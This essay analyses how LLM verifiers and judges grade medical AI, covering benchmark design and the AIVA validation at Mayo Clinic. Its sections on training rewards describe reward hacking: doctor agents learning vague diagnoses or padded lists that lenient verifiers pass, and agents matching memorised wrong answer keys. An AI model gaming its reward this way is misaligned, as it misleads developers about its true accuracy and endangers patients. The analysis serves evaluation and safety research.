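None of the four question sets is clinical, and there doesn't seem to be a medical replication yet. The closest evidence, from studies with other aims, suggests that newer verifiers follow medical references closely. Nananukul and Kejriwal also had their models answer exam questions without seeing the options, and used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare the answers with the key. It passed all 3,892 answers that repeated the key's option word for word and failed all 482 that repeated a different option. Some of the keys were probably wrong, so a verifier that often overrode its reference would probably have disagreed with the key at least once. But nobody has reported how many of those 4,374 answers had a faulty key.

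*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that an AI verifier relied too much on the reference answers. Six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged open-ended answers, and their agreement was only moderate to good (a kappa of 0.649). The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or linguistically, while the model relied more on the wording an answer shared with the reference.

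### A thousand cases with 5% wrong references

If current verifiers behave more like GPT-5 than GPT-4o, errors in the reference answers will carry over almost directly into the score. Suppose a doctor agent diagnoses 1,000 cases and is right in 80% of them. The reference is wrong in 5% of cases, independently of the agent's errors, and the verifier always follows the reference and compares the diagnoses perfectly.

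| | Cases | Agent right | Agent wrong | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference | 950 | 760 | 190 | 760 |
| Wrong reference | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 760 |

The agent's apparent accuracy is 76%, four points below its true accuracy, because the verifier fails 40 correct diagnoses. The table assumes that none of the agent's ten wrong diagnoses happens to match the wrong reference. If all ten did, the score would be 77%. In general,

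$$p = a(1 - w) + (1 - a)wm$$

where $p$ is the apparent accuracy, $a$ the true accuracy, $w$ the share of references that are wrong, and $m$ the chance that a wrong diagnosis matches a wrong reference.

The 40 correct diagnoses make up one in six of the 240 that failed. This share grows as the doctor agent improves. If the agent were right in 95% of cases, about 98 diagnoses would fail, and 48 of those, nearly half, would be correct diagnoses checked against a wrong reference answer.

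A verifier that overrides the reference could in principle accept the 40 correct diagnoses and report the true 80%. But at the rates measured with plausible swaps, GPT-4o would accept only two or three of them and GPT-5 one or two. A verifier that overrode references more often would accept more of the 40, but it would also override some correct references.

Overriding the reference helps only if the verifier's own answers are wrong less often than the reference's. Suppose the verifier ignores the reference and grades each diagnosis against its own answer, which is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the other errors. It would fail 80 of the agent's 800 correct diagnoses, twice as many as if it had followed the reference, which is wrong in 5% of cases. If the verifier's error rate were 2%, it would fail 16.

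Evidence from general tasks suggests that verifiers can judge answers poorly when they don't know the correct one. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models to grade other models' answers without a reference. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that pass. On a broad set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89 on questions that it could answer itself and 33 on those that it couldn't. Part of this gap arises instead because the verifiers passed too many answers in general, which lowers F1 most on hard questions, where fewer answers are correct.

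Overriding a reference answer changes what the score measures, even when the verifier is right. For overridden cases, the score measures whether two models agree, and they can agree because they share an error. A score reported as "80% correct against hospital diagnoses" would mislead readers if the verifier had replaced some of those diagnoses with its own.

It would be better to have the verifier follow the reference and flag any case where it disagrees. Ye and colleagues similarly used disagreement to decide which answers their physicians should recalculate. In the example with a 10% error rate, the verifier would flag about 140 to 145 of the 1,000 cases, including at least 45 of the 50 with wrong references. A physician could review the flagged cases in about a seventh of the time needed for the whole set.

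### When the doctor agent has learned the wrong key

The calculation so far assumes that the doctor agent and the reference make their mistakes independently. This fails if the agent has seen the answer key in training. Suppose a second agent is also right in 80% of the 950 cases with a correct reference, but has memorised the wrong answers to the other 50:

| | Independent agent | Agent that learned the wrong key |
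|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 800 | 760 |
| Correct diagnoses that pass | 760 | 760 |
| Wrong diagnoses that pass | 0 | 50 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Apparent accuracy | 76% | 81% |

The second agent is four points worse but scores five points higher. A verifier that always accepts the reference can't detect this, however well it compares diagnoses, because the agent's answer matches the reference. Correcting the score for the verifier's error rates wouldn't help either. A verifier that sometimes rejected the reference might catch some of the 50. In the swap experiment, GPT-4o rejected about 40% of the answers that matched a plausible false reference, which would be useful only in this situation.

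Exam questions have been public for years, so some models have probably seen them. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, did this for 26.8% of the questions. This doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can sometimes guess a question from distinctive options, and it doesn't show that the models learned any wrong answers.

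Ye and colleagues tested the effect of faulty training answers more directly. They trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate medical scores, one on MedCalc-Bench's original answers and the other on the recalculated ones. On 50 disputed cases that physicians had worked out, both copies scored 28% before training. After training, the copy that used the original answers scored 38.4% and the other scored 51.9%. Training on the original answers still helped because most of them were right, but the errors left that copy 13.5 points behind the other. On the larger test set the difference was 8.7 points, though that set was also scored against the recalculated answers, which favours the model trained on them.

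A very high score can therefore be a sign that an agent is repeating the key's errors. If 2.9% of MedQA's keys are wrong, a doctor agent that answered every question correctly would score about 97%, so one that scored 99% must have matched some of the wrong keys. The best models in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal scored 94.7%, which is below the 97% mark.

### Correct references and cases written with hindsight

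A score can overstate how well an AI diagnoses real patients even if every reference answer is correct and the verifier makes no mistakes. Benchmark developers often build cases from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know the diagnosis. The doctors choose which symptoms to include and how to describe them, which may make the case easier than it was when the patient arrived.

Zhu, Li and Mao measured this effect in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (November 2026), using a method they call HindAudit. They started from 27,489 emergency admissions in MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that MIRA also used. For 1,053 of these patients, four language models read different descriptions of the same admission and chose the most likely of 50 disease groups. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the best current ones.

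| What the model read | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Presentation-time record: sex, triage notes, vital signs, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% |
| Benchmark-style summary, written by a model from the hospital record | 39.7% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% |

The patients and correct diagnoses were the same in each row, so a perfect verifier would have reported 14 points more for the summaries and 20 more for the discharge histories, with no false passes.

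Zhu and colleagues found the gap in an exploratory analysis, then set a rule before repeating the test on 1,091 other patients from the same database. In the repeat, the gaps were 11 and 18 points. Removing disease names from every description barely changed the original gaps, so the common practice of filtering out the diagnosis doesn't solve the problem. Many of the remaining clues were ordinary clinical words, such as "melena" (black stools), which points strongly to bleeding in the gut. Format wasn't the main cause, since rewriting the presentation-time record as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

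The gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight because the descriptions also differ in how much legitimate information they contain. A doctor in an emergency department would ask when the pain began, what makes it worse and whether the patient has vomited. The discharge history contains the answers, but the presentation-time record doesn't, because MIMIC-IV has no emergency physician's notes from the time of arrival. The word "melena" in the summary is fair evidence if the patient reported black stools on arrival, but hindsight if a doctor asked about them only after a scan or blood test had pointed to bleeding. The database doesn't record which happened, so hindsight could account for anything from a small part to nearly all of the 14- or 20-point gap.

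The bound is also approximate. The presentation-time record includes past illnesses and family history taken from the discharge summary, so it may contain some hindsight. A stronger model might also gain either less or more from a well-written summary.

Simulated test results were a smaller problem. Zhu and colleagues found that giving simulators like Microsoft's gatekeeper the final diagnosis made their laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing. They didn't test imaging or pathology reports, where free text leaves more room for clues to the answer.

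Six agents that could order examinations and see the real results gained an average of 7.2 points from the summaries and 12.5 from the discharge histories, but their ranking barely changed. A benchmark built this way can therefore still help a developer choose between two doctor agents. A hospital that wants to know how often an agent will be right when a patient arrives needs cases made from what was known at that time, or at least a score on such cases alongside the main one.

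Hindsight can also make a wrong reference harder to detect. If the treating doctors settled on the wrong disease, they would tend to write a history that supports it, and their diagnosis would become the reference. A doctor agent that read the history would be more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis, and a verifier that follows the reference would pass it. The result would be similar to that of the memorised key, except that the agent would never have seen the answer. HindAudit can't measure this because it treats the recorded diagnosis as correct. Detecting it would take evidence from outside the record, such as later follow-up or an autopsy.

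## ClinVerse and HuatuoGPT-o1: verifier verdicts as training rewards

When a verifier's verdicts serve as training rewards, the doctor agent can learn to produce the answers that the verifier wrongly passes. If that happens, even an error rate that barely changes a benchmark score can do lasting damage.

### From verdict to reward

At each training step, the doctor agent gives several answers to the same case. The verifier compares each one with the reference answer, and a program turns a pass into a reward of 1 and a fail into 0. In a widely used method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the program then compares each reward with the others for that case:

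$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If two of eight answers pass, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the other six. If all eight pass, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the case. The patient's true disease affects the calculation only through the verifier's verdict.

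### HuatuoGPT-o1

HuatuoGPT-o1, from December 2024, is an early medical example. Chen and colleagues started with 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions. A model can guess from a list of options, so they used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open ones, each with a short reference answer. They dropped questions that had no single clear answer or that three small models all answered correctly, which left 40,000.

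GPT-4o was also the verifier. It received the response and the reference answer and had to reply "True" or "False". Its prompt had no rule for matching sub-types or lists. On half of the questions, GPT-4o kept revising its reasoning until an answer passed, and a smaller model learned to imitate the successful attempts. On the other half, the smaller model was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a pass, 0.1 for a fail and 0 for a response that skipped the reasoning.

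A wrong answer in the exam key could cause errors at the revision stage. After a failed attempt, GPT-4o received a prompt saying that a manual review had found its conclusion false. If the key was wrong, this prompt would steer GPT-4o away from the right diagnosis, and any attempt that eventually passed would give the smaller model a fluent argument for the wrong one.

The team checked samples of 200 verdicts by hand. GPT-4o was right in 96.5% of them in the first stage and 94.5% in the second, while a text search for the reference answer was right in 70.5% and 74.5%. This is good evidence for using a model instead of exact matching, but weaker evidence that the verdicts are safe as rewards, because accuracy doesn't separate false passes from false fails. The 5.5% of wrong verdicts in the second stage could be scattered rejections of unusual wording or repeated passes for one kind of bad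 answer, which would affect training very differently.

Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's average score on medical tests from 59.8% to 63.9%. These tests had fixed answer options, so lenient grading by GPT-4o could not have inflated the gain. The verifier was evidently good enough to improve exam performance, but this is only weak evidence about open-ended diagnosis of patients.

### ClinVerse

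ClinVerse (October 2026) rewards a whole consultation. A separate team, also Chen and colleagues, built it from 150,000 hospital cases and gave it six roles:

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Doctor agent | Questions the patient, orders tests and submits an ICD-10 code |
| Observable patient simulator | Answers from what a patient could know |
| Latent patient simulator | Holds the full record, including the diagnosis, and never talks to the doctor agent |
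| Laboratory physician | Returns recorded results and predicts missing ones |
| Environment controller | Routes requests and keeps a log |
| Diagnostic judge | Scores the finished consultation |

The diagnostic judge is a fixed program. It scores how much information the doctor agent drew from the patient, how many of the recorded tests it obtained, and whether its ICD-10 diagnosis code matches the hospital's. The codes can match on the three-character category or on the broader block of related categories.

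Most of the experiments left the model's weights unchanged and gave it lessons or tools developed from earlier cases. Only Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had its weights updated, through 30 steps of GRPO with the judge's score as the reward.

| Qwen3-8B | Original | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Patient information collected | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Abnormal test results found | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Correct block | 23.2% | 28.6% |
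| Correct category | 7.8% | 16.6% |

The share of correct categories more than doubled and came close to the 17.5% that the original model reached with the complete record. Some of this gain may come from an earlier round of training on examples, because the comparison is with the model before either kind of training. The trained agent also collected less than half as much information from the patient, even though the judge scores this. Chen and colleagues suggest it relied more on tests. That would worry me in a clinic, because the missing information can include medications and allergies.

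The paper doesn't report that clinicians checked the judge. The judge is fixed code, so persuasive wording can't sway it, which is an advantage in a reward, but its match rule is coarse. The ICD-10 category I71 covers both aneurysms and dissections of the aorta, so an agent that reports an unruptured aneurysm in a patient with a type A dissection would get full credit for the diagnosis. Training on that reward would not teach the agent to distinguish the two.

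The code can also be too strict. One agent diagnosed a bile duct stone with infection, while the hospital's main diagnosis was sepsis. Such an infection is a common cause of sepsis, so a physician might have given partial credit, but the judge gave none. The larger Qwen3-32B matched the record in only 2.5% of sepsis cases, compared with 71% of heart failure cases. Clinicians would have to read the answers to tell how many of the sepsis failures were missed diagnoses rather than differences in coding.

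### Random errors and learnable errors

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so that it passes a share $Se$ of correct answers and $1 - Sp$ of wrong ones, whatever their wording. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = Se + Sp - 1$$

$J$ also appears in the correction for apparent accuracy. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, $J$ is 0.8, so correct answers still receive higher rewards on average and the model still learns to favor them, but more slowly. In programming experiments, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) found the predicted boundary at zero, with training improving the model when $J$ was positive and making it worse when $J$ was negative.

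Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs, with a 30% chance of reversing all the rewards for any given problem. The model's score fell about two points from 89. When a small language model did the verifying, the best score was 70.4, compared with 90.0 for training on real test results. That was a single run, and it doesn't show which of the verifier's errors lowered the score.

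Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, isolated the cause by planting specific flaws in a verifier for arithmetic problems. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a certain format, learning was only delayed, because the model stopped using that format. Accepting any answer close to the right number did more harm. By about training step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and training stalled because all the answers earned the same reward. Some flaws that made the verifier accept wrong answers caused performance to collapse to near zero, even when these errors were very rare at the start.

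A loose match rule in medicine is most like the verifier that accepted numbers close to the correct answer. A doctor agent that earns full reward for "aortic dissection" gets no more reward for finding out which type the patient has.

In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the damage from a verifier's errors depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find an error and trigger it repeatedly. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. They also report that verifiers based on language models tend to err towards passing answers, and some have passed answers with no content. In one medical experiment they describe, a weak model graded answers against a checklist. The share of newly credited items that it credited wrongly rose from 39% to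 65% during training.

### How a vague answer wins

Suppose a doctor agent usually names one specific disease, and 60% of these answers are correct. The verifier passes 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so 59% of the specific answers pass. Occasionally the agent writes something like "acute cardiovascular disease" instead. A physician would never accept this as a diagnosis, but the verifier passes it 70% of the time because it is compatible with so many reference answers.

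The vague answer gets an average reward of 0.70 and the precise one 0.59, so training favours the vague one. The table uses assumed values for the share of the agent's answers that are vague, 2% at the start and 90% at the end.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vague answers | 2% | 90% |
| Apparent accuracy | 59% | 69% |
| True accuracy | 59% | 6% |
| False-pass rate | 8% | 67% |

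Before training, the verifier looks excellent because its false passes and false fails cancel out, so the agent's measured accuracy matches its true accuracy. After training, the developers would see a ten-point improvement even though the agent had become almost useless. The verifier is unchanged, but its false-pass rate has risen from 8% to 67% because the agent now mostly gives the kind of answer the verifier misjudges.

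In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose disease from pathology cases. Their verifier favoured vague descriptions that fit many diseases, and models learned to add rare diseases to every list of diagnoses because this occasionally produced a match.

### Hard cases in VerifyBench

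An improving agent makes fewer obvious mistakes, so training is likely to produce more borderline answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how well verifiers with a reference answer handle such cases in *VerifyBench*. Their ordinary set has 2,000 answers, half of them correct. The hard set has 1,000 answers on which five capable models had split three to two. At least two people labelled each answer.

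| Verifier | Ordinary set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained to verify | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Failing every answer | 50.0% | 70.9% |

I added the last row, which follows from the mix of answers. GPT-4o, the model behind HuatuoGPT-o1's verifier, scored barely higher on the hard set than a program that marks every answer wrong. Current verifiers may well do better, since the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. The questions cover mathematics, logic and general reasoning, so near-miss answers in medicine may be easier or harder to judge.

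Removing the reference answer lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 95.8% to 78.9% even on the ordinary set. Yan and colleagues also used several of the verifiers to train a small model on mathematics. Better verifiers produced larger gains, and weak ones sometimes made the model worse.

### Defences and their limits

Developers can make extra diagnoses costly. Hua and colleagues used a reward that shrinks as the list grows:

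$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the correct disease, $n$ is the length of the list, and $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward falls. At the setting used once test results were available ($\tau = 1.5$), a correct disease in first place earns a reward of 1.00 alone, 0.56 in a list of three and 0.49 in a list of ten. The first two additions lower the reward by 0.44, but the next seven lower it by only 0.07 in total, so a model that already lists three diseases could still gain by padding its list.

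They therefore added a separate penalty for contradictions and vagueness. To detect vagueness, the verifier compares the answer with the diseases that the original case report listed as alternatives. An answer that also matches most of these is too broad. This is a clever test, but only 384 of the 959 training cases had such a list.

*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the reward for lucky guesses. In cases with images, a correct diagnosis earns 10% of the full reward if the agent obtained no specialist reports, and 55% if it obtained a quarter of them. The formula counts the reports obtained, so an agent could collect reports without using them.

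Testing the agent with a different verifier from the one used in training can reveal whether it has only learned to exploit the training verifier's quirks. Hua and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5 for the final test. This helps less if the verifiers share the same weakness, and Qwen2.5-Max is related to the Qwen model that supplied the rewards. Zhan and colleagues used the same scoring procedure, a language model combined with standard disease vocabularies, for both training and evaluation. Their agent's 37.1% accuracy on 2,500 cases could therefore include wrong diagnoses that it had learned to get accepted.

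The best check on this is to have physicians grade cases that were not used in training. In *TrustMed-RL*, physicians reviewed 200 cases that the scoring procedure had passed and rated 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how well the evidence supported the diagnosis. This makes widespread exploitation less likely, though reviewing only passed cases can't show whether the procedure wrongly failed others. Hua and colleagues had one expert grade 50 cases.

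Physicians can't realistically supply the rewards. Zhan and colleagues' training run involved 36,864 consultations, which would take over 6,000 hours to grade at ten minutes each. Grading a small share during training may not be enough. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect verifier at every tenth step meant that training which would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step. Physicians who grade occasionally are therefore more likely to detect a collapse than to prevent it, and the developers would then have to repair the verifier and go back to an earlier version of the agent.

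## Mayo Clinic: a verifier tested against physicians on patients' questions

The verifiers described so far graded AI systems on simulated patients or past records. Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, tested one on answers that an AI assistant had already given to real patients. The assistant, AIVA (AI Virtual Assistant), answers questions about surgery and other procedures, such as when to stop eating beforehand or how to care for the wound. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, compared the verdicts of AIVA's automated judge with those of physicians on 1,285 exchanges from 112 patients. The judge caught about nine in ten of the wrong answers, but the results don't show how dangerous the missed ones were.

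### How AIVA answers

AIVA draws its answers from approved material rather than from a language model's general knowledge. *The Development and Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Large Language Model* (Haider, Prabha and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. That version searched a library of physician-approved guidance for the ten passages closest to the patient's question and gave the best three to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which drafted a reply. The software compared every sentence of the draft with those passages before sending it. AIVA should decline questions on other subjects, such as insurance, and direct patients with warning signs to emergency care.

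That version handled 98.4% of 250 simulated questions correctly. In the 2026 study, patients at Mayo's sites in Minnesota and Florida asked their own questions between March and August, and physicians judged 72.2% of the responses correct. The two results aren't directly comparable, because AIVA by then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and also covered the time before an operation. Still, the drop is large, and I suspect the simulated questions were easier.

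### Four classes and no reference answer

Two physicians from a pool of three graded each exchange independently and settled disagreements by discussion, with the third joining when necessary. They decided whether the question was within AIVA's scope and whether AIVA had handled it well:

| | AIVA handled it well | AIVA handled it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Question within scope | "True positive": 884 | "False negative": 324 |
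| Question out of scope | "True negative": 44 | "False positive": 33 |

"False positive" and "false negative" describe AIVA's performance, not the judge's. A "false positive" is an out-of-scope question that AIVA answered instead of declining. The broad "false negative" class includes incorrect and incomplete answers, missed emergencies and needless referrals to emergency care.

The judge, which also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the question, AIVA's response, the type of procedure and the passages AIVA had retrieved. It could also use a separate library of approved guidance. It had no reference answer, so it had to work out from the guidance what a good response would contain. If no guidance applied, it could use the model's knowledge.

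This makes the judge more like a supervising agent than like AgentClinic's moderator. The judge could in principle run while a patient waits for a reply, because the hospital's fasting instructions, unlike a confirmed diagnosis, exist before the patient asks. In this study it ran afterwards and had no effect on care.

AIVA and its judge may make the same errors. If AIVA retrieves advice for the wrong operation, a judge that relies on the same passages may approve the answer. The separate library reduces this risk, but the same model still writes and grades the answers. Haider and colleagues had noted this weakness in one of their own automated checks and recommended using a different model. Collaco and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for both tasks may have affected their results, but they didn't test a second judge model, so the effect is unknown.

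### Development and test data

To develop the judge's prompt, two physicians asked AIVA 132 invented questions, some deliberately borderline, and classified the exchanges. The team compared the judge's classifications with the physicians' and revised the prompt and its tie-breaking rules where the two differed. The final prompt contained definitions, worked examples and a fixed order of decisions, and the team ran it unchanged on the patients' exchanges.

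This separation is a strength that the revised chest-pain verifier lacked. None of the 1,285 test exchanges influenced the prompt, and the test questions came from patients, whose wording is less predictable than a physician's.

### From agreement to wrong answers passed

The judge classified 1,196 exchanges (93.1%) the same way as the physicians, with a kappa of 0.852. Agreement was lowest for out-of-scope questions that AIVA should have declined, at 28 of 33 (84.9%, 95% confidence interval about 73% to 97%). In the other five exchanges, the judge classified AIVA's response as a good answer to a legitimate question.

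Merging the four classes into correct and wrong responses gives the usual error rates:

| | Correct according to physicians | Wrong according to physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 878 | 35 |
| Judge fails | 50 | 322 |
| Total | 928 | 357 |

The verifier's sensitivity is 94.6% and its specificity is 90.2%. The estimate of its false-pass rate is much more reliable than for MIRA's evaluator or Microsoft's Judge, because its test included far more wrong answers.

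Of the 35 false passes, 23 were faulty answers to in-scope questions that the judge rated as good, and five were the out-of-scope answers above. In the remaining seven, the judge labeled the question out of scope and rated AIVA's handling of it as proper, while the physicians considered it a legitimate question that AIVA had not answered well. A patient in that position may have received no useful advice.

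Per 1,000 exchanges, 27 wrong answers pass. If the judge's error rates stay the same, this number rises and falls with AIVA's own error rate:

| AIVA's error rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (simulated questions) | 16 | 2 | 53 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 48 | 1.1% |
| 27.8% (real patients) | 278 | 27 | 39 | 3.8% |
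| 50% | 500 | 49 | 27 | 9.4% |

A hospital that had relied on the simulated test would have expected the judge to miss about two wrong answers per 1,000, not 27. The real number could be even higher if AIVA started making a new kind of mistake.

### Why balanced errors can still be dangerous

Collaco and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the 50 false fails with the 35 false passes. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and they conclude that the judge's errors were not biased in either direction. As a result, the judge's estimate of AIVA's accuracy, 71.1%, was close to the physicians' 72.2%.

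The ratio of false fails to false passes depends on AIVA's own error rate. If AIVA were wrong 10% of the time, false fails would outnumber false passes by about five to one.

More importantly, McNemar's test gives every error the same weight, even though one false pass is worse than fifty false fails. A false fail makes a physician spend a few minutes reading a good answer, while a false pass may leave a patient taking a blood thinner before surgery, or waiting at home with a swollen calf that could be a sign of a blood clot.

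Specificity has the same limitation. Suppose that 20 of the 357 wrong answers could have caused serious harm. One judge passes two of these dangerous answers and 33 minor errors, while another passes 15 dangerous answers and 20 minor errors. Both have 35 false passes and a specificity of 90.2%, but the second misses three quarters of the dangerous answers. The published results can't show which of the two AIVA's judge resembles, because the study compares only the classes, even though the judge also rates the severity of any safety concern.

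The team reviewed the 50 false fails in detail, but not the 35 false passes. In half of the 50, the judge rated the answer incomplete or not specific enough, and in another ten it failed the answer for a generic or overcautious instruction to seek emergency care. This suggests that the judge was often stricter than the physicians, but it shows only that the judge failed answers for omissions the physicians accepted. The team would have to review the false passes to learn whether the judge caught the omissions that mattered.

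Omissions deserve this attention. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises NOHARM, a test of AI advice on 1,100 tasks from cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. Depending on the system, up to 24.6% of cases contained advice that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. AI judges can be weak at spotting omissions. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, five open models matched clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm.

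An AI judge can be too harsh as often as it is too mild and still miss serious cases. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and four AI judges rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus in 25 of 380 comparisons and milder in another 25. Yet the four judges recognised only 77% to 85% of the clinicians' 106 ratings of "high potential for harm".

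### Counting errors by severity

In a better validation, physicians would grade the potential harm of each wrong answer without seeing the judge's verdict, and the study would report a separate miss rate for each level of harm. Studies rarely do this. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) examined 49 studies and found none that tested whether a judge's assessment of severity was well calibrated.

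Severe errors are uncommon, which is one obstacle to measuring how often the judge misses them. If AIVA's 357 wrong answers included 20 severe ones and the judge caught all 20, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate on severe errors would still run from 0% to about 17%. A hospital could need years to collect enough severe errors for a more precise estimate.

Researchers can instead plant errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs by AI agents in a simulated hospital record and inserted one error into each copy, such as a tenfold dose of potassium. Fixed rules assigned each error to one of four levels of potential harm. Six judges then reviewed the faulty and correct versions separately, which showed whether they recognised the error or just flagged many runs.

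| What the judges received | Most severe errors missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 11–21% | 54–56% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0% | 39–44% |
| Also the data returned by the record | 3–8% | 6–8% |

The ranges cover different instructions, and in the last row most of the judges also had the agent's reasoning. The two columns have to be read together, because judges that received the actions but not the data missed none of the most severe errors but also flagged around two in five correct runs. Physicians at a hospital using such a judge would soon ignore its warnings.

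The miss rates are rough because only 12 of the 416 planted errors were in the most severe category and no clinician reviewed the severity levels. Planted errors are most useful as a supplement to real exchanges, to cover dangerous mistakes that haven't yet occurred in them.

### Judges of clinical summaries

Hospitals may also want judges for the summaries AI systems write for clinicians. The review by Genovese and colleagues, from the same Mayo group, reports fairly favourable results for such judges. One, based on OpenAI's o3-mini, scored summaries of patient records on nine qualities, and its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with clinicians' scores (1 is perfect agreement). Another, VeriFact, checked individual sentences against the patient's record and agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of them.

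Agreement depended heavily on what the judge had to find. When a Llama model looked for contradictions within clinical notes, its kappa with human reviewers was 1.00 for the patient's gender and 0.79 for age, but only 0.32 for body parts, which matter a great deal in surgery. Genovese and colleagues warn that high overall agreement can hide blind spots for rare failures, and that few of these judges had been tested in working clinics.

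A larger German audit, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), had much less favourable results. The team used four sets of German texts from University Hospital Essen to test six models that a hospital can run on its own computers, with specialists' ratings as the reference. They tried each model with a plain prompt, with detailed rules and with worked examples, and also tried a majority vote of three models.

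| Form of judgement | Texts | Agreement with experts | Effect of replacing the experts with one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each quality, mostly from 1 to 5 | Summaries of medical reports and nursing notes | 0.62–0.87 | 57.2% of ratings changed |
| Choose the better of two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries | 0.20–0.50 | 41.7% of winners changed |
| Decide whether a section contains an error | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 0.52–0.88 | 10% of major or critical errors missed |

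Agreement here is measured with Gwet's coefficient, which is similar to kappa but less sensitive to rare categories. For the last column, Pakull and colleagues picked one well-performing judge for each form.

The 57.2% figure counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5, so it sounds worse than it is. The direction of the changes is more worrying. The judge rated the accuracy of the report summaries 0.66 points too high on average, and it rated the thoroughness of the nursing summaries about a point too low. In the paired comparisons, experts preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time, while the judge preferred it only 66.3% of the time. Every model also changed its choice in 17% to 34% of cases when the two texts swapped places.

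The error-detection results show why a hospital shouldn't select a judge by its agreement with experts alone. The configuration that found the most major and critical errors (90%) had the lowest agreement with the experts (0.52) because it raised so many false alarms. The one that found the fewest (13%) was based on Google's medically trained MedGemma. The 90% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, since the team chose that configuration after seeing how all of them performed on the same letters.

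It is similar to the 9.8% of wrong answers that AIVA's judge passed, but Pakull and colleagues counted only errors that an oncologist had graded major or critical. The AIVA study counted every wrong answer, including trivial ones.

Improving a judge on one form could make it worse on another. Worked examples made one Qwen model 10 points more accurate at choosing between texts, but reduced the share of errors it found by 15 points. No prompt improved any model on all three forms. Pakull and colleagues conclude that validation in one form may not carry over to the others. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because each form used different texts, and differences in their difficulty could explain part of the variation.

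The audit also tested no closed models, which include the strongest current ones, so it doesn't show that AIVA's judge is unreliable. But given the audit's findings, Mayo's result, which comes from sorting single responses into classes, is weak evidence that the same judge could score summaries or choose between two versions of AIVA.

### What the local validation supports

Mayo's study supports using this version of the judge to help physicians review AIVA's exchanges at these two sites. If physicians had read only the 372 responses that the judge failed (29% of the total), they would have seen 322 of the 357 wrong answers. They would still need to check a random sample of the responses that the judge passed, because about four in 100 of those were wrong. Patients receive the answers before this review, so someone would also have to contact those who got dangerous advice.

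The study doesn't support letting the judge block or release answers on its own. Justifying that would require a prospective test that measured delays and harm as well as agreement.

The paper's confidence intervals are also too narrow, because the 112 patients contributed about 11 exchanges each and questions from one patient tend to be similar. If the judge's results on the same patient's exchanges had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on the 93.1% would grow from about 1.4 percentage points to 2. Including more patients would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty from having three physicians from one health system set the standard.

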